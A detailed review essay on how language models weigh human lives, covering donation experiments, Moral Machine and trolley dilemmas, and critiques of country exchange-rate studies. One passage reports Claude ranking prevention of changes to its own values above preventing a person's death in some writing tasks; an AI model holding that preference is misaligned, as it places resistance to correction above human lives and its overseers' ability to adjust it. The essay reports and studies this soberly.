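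A further experiment compared three versions of the lesson. One said that people respond more to individuals, and another that they respond less to statistics. The third called the difference irrational and told the model to be consistent and give where the money would do the most good. The effect persisted with all three, with a d of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.27 respectively. The instruction to be consistent made little difference, which is harder to explain as role-play.

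### Arithmetic, feelings and side-by-side choices

People and models agreed more closely when the researchers tried to change the donor's frame of mind. Small's team had some people do arithmetic before reading the letter and others describe their feelings about words such as "baby". The arithmetic group gave less to Rokia than the feelings group, but the exercises made no clear difference to how much people gave after reading the statistics.

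Raiyan gave models similar exercises. The models gave named children $2.84 after arithmetic and $3.35 after describing feelings, while gifts to statistical victims changed only slightly. Raiyan had no group without an exercise, but in two other experiments with the same letters and role, models gave named children $2.94 and $3.00, so describing feelings probably raised gifts more than arithmetic lowered them. Raiyan lists arithmetic as a remedy that cut the effect from a d of 0.51 to 0.08, but 0.51 is the difference between the two exercises in gifts to named children, so it is not a baseline for the effect.

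The evidence for joint evaluation as a remedy is even weaker. When models saw only one kind of victim, they gave $2.94 to the named child and $2.78 after the statistics. In a third condition they saw both and divided the $5 between Rokia, a general fund for the food crisis and themselves. On average they gave Rokia $2.47, gave the fund $1.28 and kept $1.31. (These add up to $5.06, which Raiyan attributes to rounding.)

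So models that could compare the two causes directly gave Rokia almost twice as much as the fund for millions of people. Raiyan still concludes that joint evaluation halves the effect, because gifts in the combined condition averaged $2.85, close to the $2.94 for Rokia alone. But those averages show only that the statistics did little to reduce giving, not that the models treated the two causes more equally.

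By contrast, people's average gift to Rokia fell from $2.38 to $1.43 when Small and colleagues added the statistics to her letter. They also cite a study by Kogut and Ritov in which people who saw either a single identified child or an identified group gave more to the child, while people who saw both gave similar amounts to each.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Raiyan's most surprising result concerns prompts that tell a model to think before it answers. If the effect comes from a quick emotional response, as Small's team argued it does in people, reasoning should weaken it. Raiyan compared a prompt without this instruction to three that each asked the model to think step by step about something different.

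| What the prompt told the model to think about | Named child | Statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| The situation, the donation's impact, how many it could help, the most effective use of the money | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| The victims' feelings, daily life and suffering | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Lives saved per dollar, cost-effectiveness, total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

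The general instruction raised d from 0.15 to 0.41, and the cost-effectiveness instruction removed the effect. Raiyan attributes the increase to the model building up emotional reasons as it writes step by step, with each reason reinforcing the last. Raiyan did not check this against the models' written reasoning. The results in the table also count against it, because the instruction to think about suffering should have produced the most emotional text but produced a smaller gap than the general instruction.

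The wording of the general instruction suggests another explanation. The model was asked about the donation's impact, and only Rokia's letter describes any. A model looking for evidence of impact would find it only in that letter, so it may have reasoned correctly from letters that gave it unequal information. A fair test would state in both letters what the same $5 buys.

Another problem is that the strict answer format put the donation first and a short explanation last, so a model that followed it literally would have chosen the amount before writing any reasons. Some of the 16 models also reason at length before every answer, whatever the prompt asks. The four conditions therefore differ in what the model was told to consider, but not reliably in how much it reasoned before choosing.

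Raiyan recommends adding the cost-effectiveness instruction to systems that allocate aid. On these figures it would help. It also has an advantage over the lesson Small's team gave to people, because it closed the gap by raising gifts to statistical victims by 40 cents rather than by cutting gifts to the named child. But because the instruction tells the model which values to apply, this result is not evidence that models reach an impartial answer by thinking harder.

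### A child in Appalachia or in Mali

The last experiment tested for parochial bias. Some prompts described a seven-year-old girl who needed medical treatment her family could not afford. Depending on the prompt, the girl was Emily from Appalachia in the United States, Katya from Moldova or Rokia from Mali. Other prompts gave statistics about children in the same three places.

Models gave an average of $4.08 for Emily and $3.80 for Rokia (d = 0.30). After reading the statistics, they gave almost equal amounts, $2.88 for Appalachia and $2.80 for Mali.

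Raiyan attributes the 28-cent gap between the two girls largely to GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 for the American child and $2.76 for the Malian one. If all 16 models are weighted equally, this $1.77 difference would account for about 11 of the 28 cents. That is by far the largest contribution from any model, but some of the others must also have favoured the American child. Models that gave everyone the $5 maximum, such as the instruction-tuned Llamas, could not show a preference. Raiyan reads their equal gifts as a sign that post-training may have reduced cultural bias, but the $5 limit explains them just as well.

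The details of the stories make the preference for Emily seem harder to defend. Raiyan describes the girls' conditions as equally severe, but Emily weighs 35 pounds and Rokia 28, so Rokia seems to be in greater danger. A few dollars also usually buy more medical care in Mali than in the United States. A donor who ignored nationality would have had some reason to favour Rokia.

Whether this counts as favouring one's own group depends on whom the model was imitating. The prompt didn't give the participant's nationality, but the payment was in dollars, so models may have assumed the participant was American. Americans show a similar preference. In an extension of their replication, Majumder and colleagues found that people were more willing to help eight identified children from their own group than eight from another (d = 0.29). For a single child, the effect was too small to distinguish from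 chance in their sample (d = 0.18).

The gap between named and statistical victims was much larger in this experiment than in the first one, at $1.20 for Appalachia and $1.00 for Mali. The letters probably explain most of the increase, because the prompt invited the model to help pay for "the medical treatment described below" and the statistical letters described no treatment. They gave poverty rates and numbers of sick children, while the other letters described a girl who would probably die without the money.

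## More lives against fewer in side-by-side dilemmas

In the donation experiments, gifts fell as the number of victims rose, but the prompts usually gave the models only one number at a time. Other researchers present two groups side by side and make the model choose which to save. Most models then choose the larger group, and some do so more consistently than people. These dilemmas were not designed to test whether a hundred lives count for a hundred times as much as one.

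### The Moral Machine

The best-known test of this kind comes from *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which used a website to collect almost 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and either choice kills one group and spares the other. Visitors click on the outcome they think is better. Nine factors vary, including the characters' age, sex and social status, whether they are people or pets, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are.

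To test the effect of numbers, the software puts the same one to four characters on both sides, then adds more to one side, up to a total of five. The choice might be between a doctor and a boy on one side and a doctor, a boy and two women on the other. All the deaths are certain.

Awad and colleagues estimate the weight of each factor by comparing how often the car spares characters with and without it, averaged over random combinations of the other factors. For numbers, this comes to roughly:

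weight = share of choices that spare the larger group − share that spare the smaller group

A weight of 1 means always sparing the larger group, and 0 means that numbers make no difference. People's average weight was about 0.5, which corresponds to sparing the larger group about 75 percent of the time. Sparing more lives was one of their three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over pets and the young over the old.

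### How models compare with people

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, turned the dilemmas into text and gave up to 50,000 of them to each of four models. GPT-4 favoured the larger group more strongly than people did. Favouring the larger group was the strongest of the nine preferences for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. PaLM 2 leaned slightly towards saving the smaller group, but this was probably a mistake, because when Takemoto asked it to explain such choices, it often replied that they would result in fewer deaths.

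*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), a follow-up, covered 52 models. It reports weights above 0.9 for GPT-4 models, compared with about 0.6 to 0.7 for people. The human figure is higher than the average of 0.5, probably because it describes dilemmas with four extra characters, as in Takemoto's earlier study. A few small models favoured the smaller group.

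GPT-4 therefore gives numbers more weight than people do on average, but it may not be more extreme than individual people. A human weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone spares the larger group three times out of four, or that half of people always spare it and the other half ignore numbers. In the second case, a model with a weight of 0.9 would resemble many of the people in the survey.

Some of the gap may also come from how decisive the models are. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) added randomness to models' internal computations as they answered Moral Machine dilemmas. The models became less certain, and their choices moved closer to people's. Random errors pull the measured weight of each factor towards zero, so they can bring a very decisive model closer to the milder human average without making its values more human.

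Models also seem to favor larger groups less strongly in a harder test. In the Moral Machine's number dilemmas, the larger group includes a copy of everyone in the smaller one, so there is little reason to prefer the smaller group except the law, whether the car must swerve, or who is in the car. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) sets one person against two or five people of a different kind, such as one doctor against five criminals. Averaged over dozens of models, they chose to save the larger group 79 percent of the time when they reasoned before deciding, and 64 percent when they decided first. On the Moral Machine scale, those shares are weights of about 0.58 and 0.28. Nobody gave these dilemmas to people, so we can't tell from them whether models give numbers more or less weight than people do.

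Samway and colleagues also compared six reasoning models with similar ordinary models told to think step by step. The reasoning models saved the larger group 87 to 100 percent of the time, and the ordinary ones 58 to 95 percent. The gap was widest for the smallest pair, based on Llama 3.1 8B, with 87 percent for the reasoning model and 58 percent for the ordinary one.

### Larger models and human preferences

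The broadest comparison so far is Takemoto (2026), *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*. It covers 75 model configurations, with 270 million to a trillion parameters. (The sizes of the proprietary models are estimates.) Takemoto calculated a weight for each of the nine factors and combined the gaps between model and human weights into one distance:

distance = √(sum of the nine squared gaps)

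This distance D fell as model size S rose, in proportion to S^−0.10, so a tenfold increase cuts the distance by about 21 percent and a thousandfold increase halves it. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Newer models were no closer to people than older ones of the same size, but nearly all of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the test could easily have missed a gradual change.

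Reasoning models' judgments were also closer to people's, especially among small models. Takemoto's fitted equation implies that reasoning reduces the distance from human judgments by about 30 percent for a model with 1 billion parameters and by about 9 percent for one with 100 billion, and that the advantage disappears at around 500 billion.

A model can be closer to people overall without weighing numbers as they do. The paper reports only the combined distance, and the nine separate weights are in an online data file. A model could move closer to people on age and social status while its weight on numbers rises from 0.6 to 0.95, well past the human average. This could reconcile Takemoto's result with that of Samway and colleagues, whose reasoning models chose the larger group almost every time. Alternatively, reasoning may mainly help small models that had given numbers too little weight.

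### The trolley problem and its wording

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) proposed that better reasoning makes models more utilitarian, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. They used two classic dilemmas. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person in front of it. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini endorsed the sacrifice much more often than the non-reasoning model GPT-4o.

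They told the model that it knew the trolley problem, but did not describe it. They then asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no. The model therefore had to recall the scenario and also advise a user on whether to kill someone.

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment in March 2026 with four OpenAI models. Himmelreich also tried three changes to the prompt: reversing the order of "Yes or No", describing the scenario in full, and asking whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. The table shows how often each model answered yes to pulling the lever.

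| Model | Original prompt | Order reversed | Scenario described | "Morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |

GPT-4o's low score came mostly from refusals and unclear answers, which made up 69 percent of its replies to the original prompt, rather than from answers against pulling the lever. Himmelreich blames the advisory wording, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o said yes every time when the prompt simply described the scenario. It seems to have refused only when the prompt both asked for advice and named the famous problem without describing it.

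The agreement between the four models is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-4o mini kept saying yes even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so we can infer little from its answers about how it weighs lives. It is also easier to say yes to the permissibility question, since someone can think it permissible either to pull the lever or not to. The described scenario provides better evidence. GPT-4o and both reasoning models said yes to it at least 94 percent of the time.

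GPT-4o's answers also changed with the date. It said yes to the original prompt 30 percent of the time on March 5 and 14 percent on March 14, although the model version was the same. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters.

The original finding partly held in the footbridge dilemma. When the prompt described the scenario, o3-mini endorsed the push 71 percent of the time and o3 43 percent, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never did. The original prompt hid most of this difference because the reasoning models usually refused to answer it. The lever and footbridge dilemmas both set one life against five, so a model that only counted lives would answer them the same way. GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever but rejected the push, as many people do.

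A model can give more utilitarian answers without giving more weight to the number of people affected. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had two or three copies of a model discuss dilemmas for six rounds. All six models tested became more accepting of directly harming one person to benefit others. Human groups shift in the same direction because they become more sensitive to consequences, but in the models the researchers found weaker sensitivity to moral rules or greater impartiality between strangers and familiar people.

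### Details that change the answer

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested how much an extra detail changes a moral choice when the number of people involved stays the same. They gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering, or replaced the strangers with the reader's family or friends. A survey of 132 people covered 20 of the dilemmas. The table shows the average increase in support for breaking the rule, in percentage points.

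| Added detail | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of breaking the rule | 10 | 8 |
| Vivid suffering | 6 | 11 |
| A family member or friend | 5 | 12 |

The models responded most to stated benefits, while people responded most to personal ties. The columns are only roughly comparable because the models' averages come from a larger set of 108 dilemmas.

The averages don't show some extreme reversals in individual dilemmas. One dilemma asked whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. Mentioning the harm that a ban would prevent made people moderately more likely to choose the ban, while some models went from never choosing it to always choosing it. A mention of "sleepless nights and anxiety" also completely reversed the choice of some GPT-4-series and Claude models. But when a dilemma included an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians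 were in danger, the added details hardly changed the models' choices, even though they changed people's a great deal.

The human shift is moderate because only some people would choose differently, but each person who does reverses completely. A complete reversal by a single model is therefore less strange than the comparison makes it seem. It is still a concern for anyone who relies on a model's advice, because the same model may advise millions of people, and one added clause could change the advice they all receive.

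Some of the shifts were reasonable. The extra clause in the hostage dilemma repeats one benefit of killing the leader and adds a new one, that it could also prevent further crimes. But models that respond so strongly to a mention of benefits may also give numbers more weight in a Moral Machine prompt, which lists every death, than in an ordinary request, where they would have to work out how many people are at risk.

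### Ranking by number and weighing by number

A model that always saves the larger group prefers 1,000 lives to 999 as reliably as it prefers five lives to one. Its choices rank the outcomes but do not show how much better one is than another. Saving more people requires no extra sacrifice in these dilemmas, so a model that places even a tiny value on each additional life will choose the larger group. The Moral Machine also never puts more than five characters on a side, whereas the largest number in the birds study was a hundred times the smallest.

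Choices between unequal risks could reveal more. Suppose that a model can save 100 people for certain or take a 50 percent chance of saving a larger number, with nobody saved otherwise. The researcher raises the larger number until the model switches to the gamble. If the model picks the option with the higher expected value, the switching point depends on how value grows with the number of lives n:

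| Value of saving n lives | Number at which the gamble is equally good |
|---|---|
| n (proportional) | 200 |
| √n | 400 |
| ln(1 + n) (logarithmic) | 10,200 |
| n / (n + 100) (levels off) | No number is enough |

All four choosers would save five people over one and 1,000 over 999, so they would all score perfectly in a forced choice between rescues that are sure to succeed. The differences between them matter in practice because Mazeika and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to models' choices about numbers of lives.

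A model might also refuse the gamble because it prefers certainty, even if it values every life equally. The researcher could check this by making both options risky, with a 10 percent chance of saving 100 people against a 5 percent chance of saving more. The numbers in the table would stay the same, but a special preference for certainty would no longer affect the choice. People would have to answer the same questions too, because their choices about certain deaths may be a poor guide to their choices about risks. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which people wanted a self-driving car to stay in its lane and brake, whether or not this did the most good.

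A researcher could also test a model by asking how much of a public health budget should go to saving 10, 100 or 1,000 people, with a separate conversation for each number. If the model gave every life equal weight, the acceptable cost would rise tenfold each time. A government could afford such increases, unlike the households in the birds study.

A dilemma could also make saving more people depend on a morally objectionable act. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes experiments that varied how many pedestrians a car could save by sacrificing its passenger. Most people chose the sacrifice once it would save two or more pedestrians, even when they took the passenger's point of view. The footbridge dilemma would be a stronger test for models. GPT-4o never endorsed pushing one person to save five, but Himmelreich did not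 ask about 500 or 5,000. Testing larger numbers could show whether GPT-4o ever endorses the push and, if so, how many lives must be at stake.

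## Lives compared by country

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. This figure is an *exchange rate*, which is how many units of one outcome are worth one unit of another, as implied by a model's choices. The researchers calculated the rate from many simpler choices, since GPT-4o never stated it, and its meaning depends heavily on how they did so.

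### From choices to an exchange rate

Each prompt presents two "observations about the state of the world" and asks which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. One option might be "10 people from Nigeria are saved from terminal illness" and the other the same sentence about 50 people from Germany. Mazeika and colleagues ran each prompt ten times in most experiments, and always repeated it with the options swapped. If a model picked the Nigerian option nine times when it came first and seven times when it came second, that option's overall share would be 16 out of 20, or 80 percent.

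The next step turns these shares into fitted utilities. The researchers used a formula named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and looked for the values that best predict the choices:

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns 0 into 50 percent, 1 into 84 percent and 2 into 98 percent. A share of 80 percent means that the Nigerian option's utility is higher by about 0.84 times the combined spread. To save money, the researchers compared only some pairs of outcomes, using a program to choose pairs whose utilities looked close or which had few comparisons so far.

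Finally, the researchers took all the outcomes for one country and fitted a curve that relates utility to the number of lives N:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Since ln 1 is zero, b is the utility of saving one person. The slope a measures scope sensitivity. Doubling the number of lives adds about 0.69 × a to the utility, whether the number goes from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000.

Two outcomes are equally good when their utilities are equal, so a₁ ln N₁ + b₁ = a₂ ln N₂ + b₂. If both countries have the same slope a, this simplifies to

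N₂ / N₁ = exp((b₁ − b₂) / a)

The gap b₁ − b₂ is the model's preference for one life in the first country over one life in the second. Dividing the gap by *a* converts that preference into a number of lives. The table shows this calculation for two models with the same gap of 1.5. The percentages are for a combined spread of 1.

| | a = 0.5 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses one life in country 1 over one in country 2 | 93% | 93% |
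| Chooses two lives over one in the same country | 64% | 85% |
| Lives in country 2 equal to one in country 1 | 20 | 2.7 |

Both models favour the first country equally strongly when one life is at stake on each side. One has a much higher exchange rate only because it responds weakly to the number of lives. A rate of 20 to 1 could therefore come from an extreme national preference, or from a milder one in a model that hardly distinguishes one life from two.

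A low slope also magnifies errors. Mazeika and colleagues dropped any group whose utilities fit the curve with a mean squared error above 0.05, which still allows a typical error of up to about 0.22. With a slope of 0.5, an error of that size in the utility gap between two countries changes the exchange rate by a factor of about 1.6.

When the slopes differ, the rate depends on how many lives are compared. Suppose one life is worth the same in both countries, but the slope is 1 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Then 1,000 lives in the first country are worth about 5,600 in the second. Mazeika and colleagues combine rates calculated in both directions into one figure, which hides this dependence.

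Thurstone's method measures how reliably a model picks one outcome over another. A model that picks 1,000 lives over 100 as reliably as 100 over 10 will get roughly equal steps in utility, however much it values the extra lives. The logarithmic curve therefore does not show that a model values 1,000 lives only three times as much as ten. The exchange rate avoids this problem because it depends only on where two utilities are equal.

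### GPT-4o's ranking

GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan more than lives in China, and lives in China much more than lives in the United States. *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, by the anonymous blogger arctotherium (2025), gives the full order from the paper's chart, from most to least valued: Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. On that reading, one Nigerian life is worth roughly 20 American lives. In a similar experiment on religion, one atheist life was worth about ten Christian lives.

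GPT-4o's order runs roughly from poorer countries to richer ones, with Americans last. This is not ordinary in-group favouritism. GPT-4o has no nationality, and if it had inherited one from its American developer or its largely English training text, it should have put Americans first. By contrast, in Raiyan's donation experiment, where models played a human participant who was paid in dollars, they gave slightly more to an American child than to a Malian one.

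Because the prompt compares one life with another, a preference for helping poorer people is harder to defend than it would be for equal sums of money, which do more good in Nigeria. Someone might argue that an American with a terminal illness has other chances of treatment, so one version of the prompt tries to exclude this by adding that the patients "would otherwise die". The paper's first author said in a public discussion of the results that this addition made little difference to the rates.

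A different ambiguity mattered much more. The model has to choose which observation it would prefer, so it could be judging two pieces of news, and the prompt doesn't specify that the people in the rejected option will die. A reader of the paper reran the experiment with the released code, then changed the prompt to specify who would be saved and who would die under each option.

| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths stated |
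|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives equal to one Nigerian life | about 12 | about 2 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

This was an informal test, but the smaller GPT-4o mini also showed much weaker preferences with the new wording. GPT-4o's ranking of the countries stayed the same, but most of the gap between them disappeared. The first author replied that the two prompts describe different states of the world, so their utilities need not match, and that the original was never meant to present an either-or choice. That is a fair defence of the method, but it undermines the paper's description of GPT-4o as "willing to trade off" ten American lives for a Japanese one, because a trade is an either-or choice.

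The first author also reported that the rates were much closer to one when models were allowed to reason before answering. If so, the published figures describe models' immediate answers better than the answers they give after reasoning.

### Allowing a neutral answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking came from forcing GPT-4o to choose. They presented every pair of the same 11 countries in both orders, three times each, and had the model rate its preference using two scales. The four-point scale required it to favour one country or the other, while the five-point scale had "No preference" in the middle.

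On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries got the same score. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are largely products of the question format. In their wider experiments with opinion surveys, reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, also often moved models' answers by more than the typical difference between national populations.

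Defenders of forced choices can reply that the neutral answer hides a preference. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny any national preference when asked directly. "No preference" is also the safest reply to an offensive question, and a developer may well have trained the model to give it. On this view, Khan and colleagues measured trained politeness rather than underlying preferences.

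The defenders also have evidence that a forced choice need not create a ranking where none exists. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Always picking "A" apparently indicated indifference, which averaging the two orders correctly records as a 50 percent share for each option. Averaging also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices across a wide range of models. If GPT-4o had been indifferent between countries in this way, they would have received equal values, so something systematic influenced its choices.

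But a systematic tip can be very weak. Someone who thinks all lives equal, and has to choose between one Nigerian and one American, might pick the Nigerian every time simply to settle the matter. Nationality would then break ties without outweighing a single life. To distinguish such a tie-break from a real difference in weight, the numbers have to be unequal:

| Choice | Nationality only breaks ties | One Nigerian life equals 20 American lives |
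|---|---|---|
| 1 Nigerian or 1 American | The Nigerian | The Nigerian |
| 1 Nigerian or 2 Americans | The Americans | The Nigerian |
| 1 Nigerian or 10 Americans | The Americans | The Nigerian |
| 1 Nigerian or 50 Americans | The Americans | The Americans |

The exchange-rate method uses unequal numbers of lives, so its original result is evidence that models use nationality for more than breaking ties. The rerun with the deaths stated is much weaker evidence, because most of its fitted rates fall between 1 and 2. In a test that doubles the number of lives at each step, a model that used nationality only to break ties could have a fitted rate anywhere in that range.

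Offering a neutral answer in the middle rows would test whether the model's neutrality is a refusal to judge. A model that values lives equally should save ten Americans over one Nigerian. If it answered "No preference", it would be refusing to judge, and the defenders would be right to distrust its neutrality. Until someone runs that version, the results show only that GPT-4o won't endorse a national ranking when the five-point scale lets it avoid one, and that it leans in a consistent direction when forced to choose. Neither method reliably measures the size of that lean.

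### The same choice inside a writing task

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities they measured depended on the prompts' wording. They translated the prompts into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and placed the question after long stretches of code. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

A strong correlation between the utilities measured under two wordings does not guarantee that the exchange rates are similar. Suppose a model's utilities for saving 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 people in each of two countries rise with the natural log of the number of lives, with a slope of 1. If the countries are equal under one wording and have a gap of 1 under the other, the two sets of utilities correlate at 0.98, but the exchange rate changes from 1 to 2.7. The correlation stays high because most of the variation comes from the number of lives,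 which has the same effect under both wordings.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, made a larger change by placing the choices inside four writing tasks: a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post and a video blog script. Their baseline was a neutral prompt with no task. They tested five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and let each reason for a few hundred words before choosing.

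Only about half of the study's more than 1.2 million choices concern utilities. The rest compare 15 countries on traits such as beauty, culture and democracy. The utility choices cover 50 outcomes, including money, animals, nuclear war and the shutdown of the AI itself. Fourteen of these outcomes concern human life. For each of seven world regions, one outcome is preventing one death and another is adding one year of life.

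Across all 50 outcomes, the ranking barely changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. Every model ranked curing a disease above owing money in every task. The order of the 14 outcomes about human life was less stable. For the two tasks that disagreed most, the correlation averaged 0.71 across models, the lowest of the six categories. It was 0.42 for Qwen3 30B but 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

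Claude was inconsistent in a different comparison, between preventing a change to its own values and preventing one person's death. When it was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing the change higher for deaths in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three settings. Testing Claude only with the neutral prompt would not have revealed this.

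The study's best-known figure is a median 2.47-fold shift in exchange rates. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one outcome's utility by the other's in each of the five settings, then divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest. The median across all pairs was 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.68 for Claude, and 2.47 is the average of the five models' medians. The pairs include outcomes involving bees and bank balances as well as people. For human life measured against $1 million, the typical shift was smaller, at 1.84-fold.

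These ratios also differ from the exchange rates of Mazeika and colleagues. Trhlik and colleagues never varied the number of lives, so a utility twice as high does not mean that one life is worth two. On the logarithmic curve with a slope of 0.5, doubling the gap between two countries from 0.75 to 1.5 raises the lives-for-lives rate from about 4.5 to 20, so a modest change in utilities could change the rate by more than 2.47-fold. The 2.47-fold figure may also be inflated, because the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest, and a ratio can become very large when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. For Mistral Small 4, the shift exceeded 155-fold in the most extreme 5 percent of pairs.

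The comparison of countries' traits controls better for noise. On Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced a statistically significant difference in 37 percent of tests, compared with 10 percent for paraphrasing the prompt and 5 percent for changing the temperature. All five models leaned more towards countries of the Global South in the video script, and more towards the Global North in the neutral prompt, than they did on average. The neutral prompt, which most researchers use, is therefore itself an unusual setting.

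Similar inconsistencies appear when the stakes are only money. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), six models estimated what a described customer would pay for flights, flats and hotel rooms, and what price change would make the customer indifferent between two offers. No single set of dollar values fit both kinds of answer. Given this inconsistency, a model's exact price for a life deserves little trust.

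### Working for a preferred outcome

If a model treated its rankings as goals, it might try harder on work that would bring about an outcome it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

The researchers first fitted utilities for each model, using its choices about countries, religions, animals and political policies. The results were as coherent as in the original study. The utilities predicted 94 percent of held-out choices, and within each country, religion or species, saving more lives almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

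The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and named the outcome a sponsor would fund if the model's work won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the two pieces of work without seeing which outcome each would fund.

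| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2 percent is indistinguishable from chance, with a confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6 percent. The judges could evidently recognise better work, since appeals to do well clearly improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. Neither wider gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing an essay helped.

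Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the rankings do not act as incentives, at least for this kind of work. Their result is weaker evidence about nationality in particular, because even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not improve the writing compared with a prompt in which nothing was at stake. Specifying that those people were Nigerian would probably not improve it either, even if the model's national preference were real.

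The rankings are more likely to matter when the task itself is to choose between people. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. An aid agency that asks a model where to send medicine has more reason to worry about the rankings than a company that asks it for a grant proposal.

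### Later models

In October 2025, arctotherium reran the exchange-rate experiment on newer models. The runs used the released code and the same 11 countries. They show how much the results vary between models:

| Model | Prompt describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lives saved | Nigerians first, Americans and Europeans far lower |
| Kimi K2 | Lives saved | Order close to GPT-4o's, but Nigerians worth less than two Americans |
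| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Lives saved | Nigerians highest, only 33% above the French, who were lowest |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Lives saved | Nearly equal, with Americans first |
| GPT-5 | Deaths | Almost exactly equal |
| GPT-5 Mini | Deaths | Chinese and Pakistanis high, Americans and Indians low |
| GPT-5 Nano | Deaths | One Pakistani worth almost 50 Americans |

GPT-5 may not improve on GPT-4o as much as its near equality suggests, because arctotherium ran out of money before testing it on lives saved by country, and prompts about saving lives can give different results from prompts about deaths. When the groups were races instead of countries, Gemini 2.5 Flash valued people from the Middle East far above white people in the prompts about saving lives, but below them in the prompts about deaths. Many of the replies about deaths were also unusable.

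The runs have other limits. One person paid for them and chose the models partly by price, no model could reason before answering, and every question was a forced choice with no neutral option. GPT-4o's rates looked most extreme under these conditions.

GPT-5 Nano's results show how misleading the final ratio can be. Arctotherium published some of the model's fitted utilities, which put one American death at −0.026 and one Pakistani death at −0.049. Given their spreads, Thurstone's formula predicts that the model would choose the American death over the Pakistani one 51 percent of the time, which is almost even odds. The ratio of almost 50 to 1 must come from how the fitted curves behave at larger numbers of deaths, or from noise. The curve for China even sloped the wrong way, so that more deaths counted as better.

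A model's valuation of a group can depend on the label used as much as on the people it describes. In a separate run on immigration status, GPT-5 valued an "undocumented immigrant" about eleven times as much as an "illegal alien", though the two terms largely refer to the same people. This ratio is inferred from the rates arctotherium gives for each term against a third group. The model may be responding to the tone of the phrase, and country names also carry associations.

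Zhou and Ackerman fitted rankings for seven models from 2026 and list each model's three highest and three lowest outcomes involving countries. All 21 of the highest involve groups of 60 people from African or Asian countries, such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Yemen. All 21 of the lowest involve a single person, most often from Russia or Saudi Arabia, each of which appears for five of the seven models. Norway, Germany, Finland, Britain and the United States also appear among the lowest.

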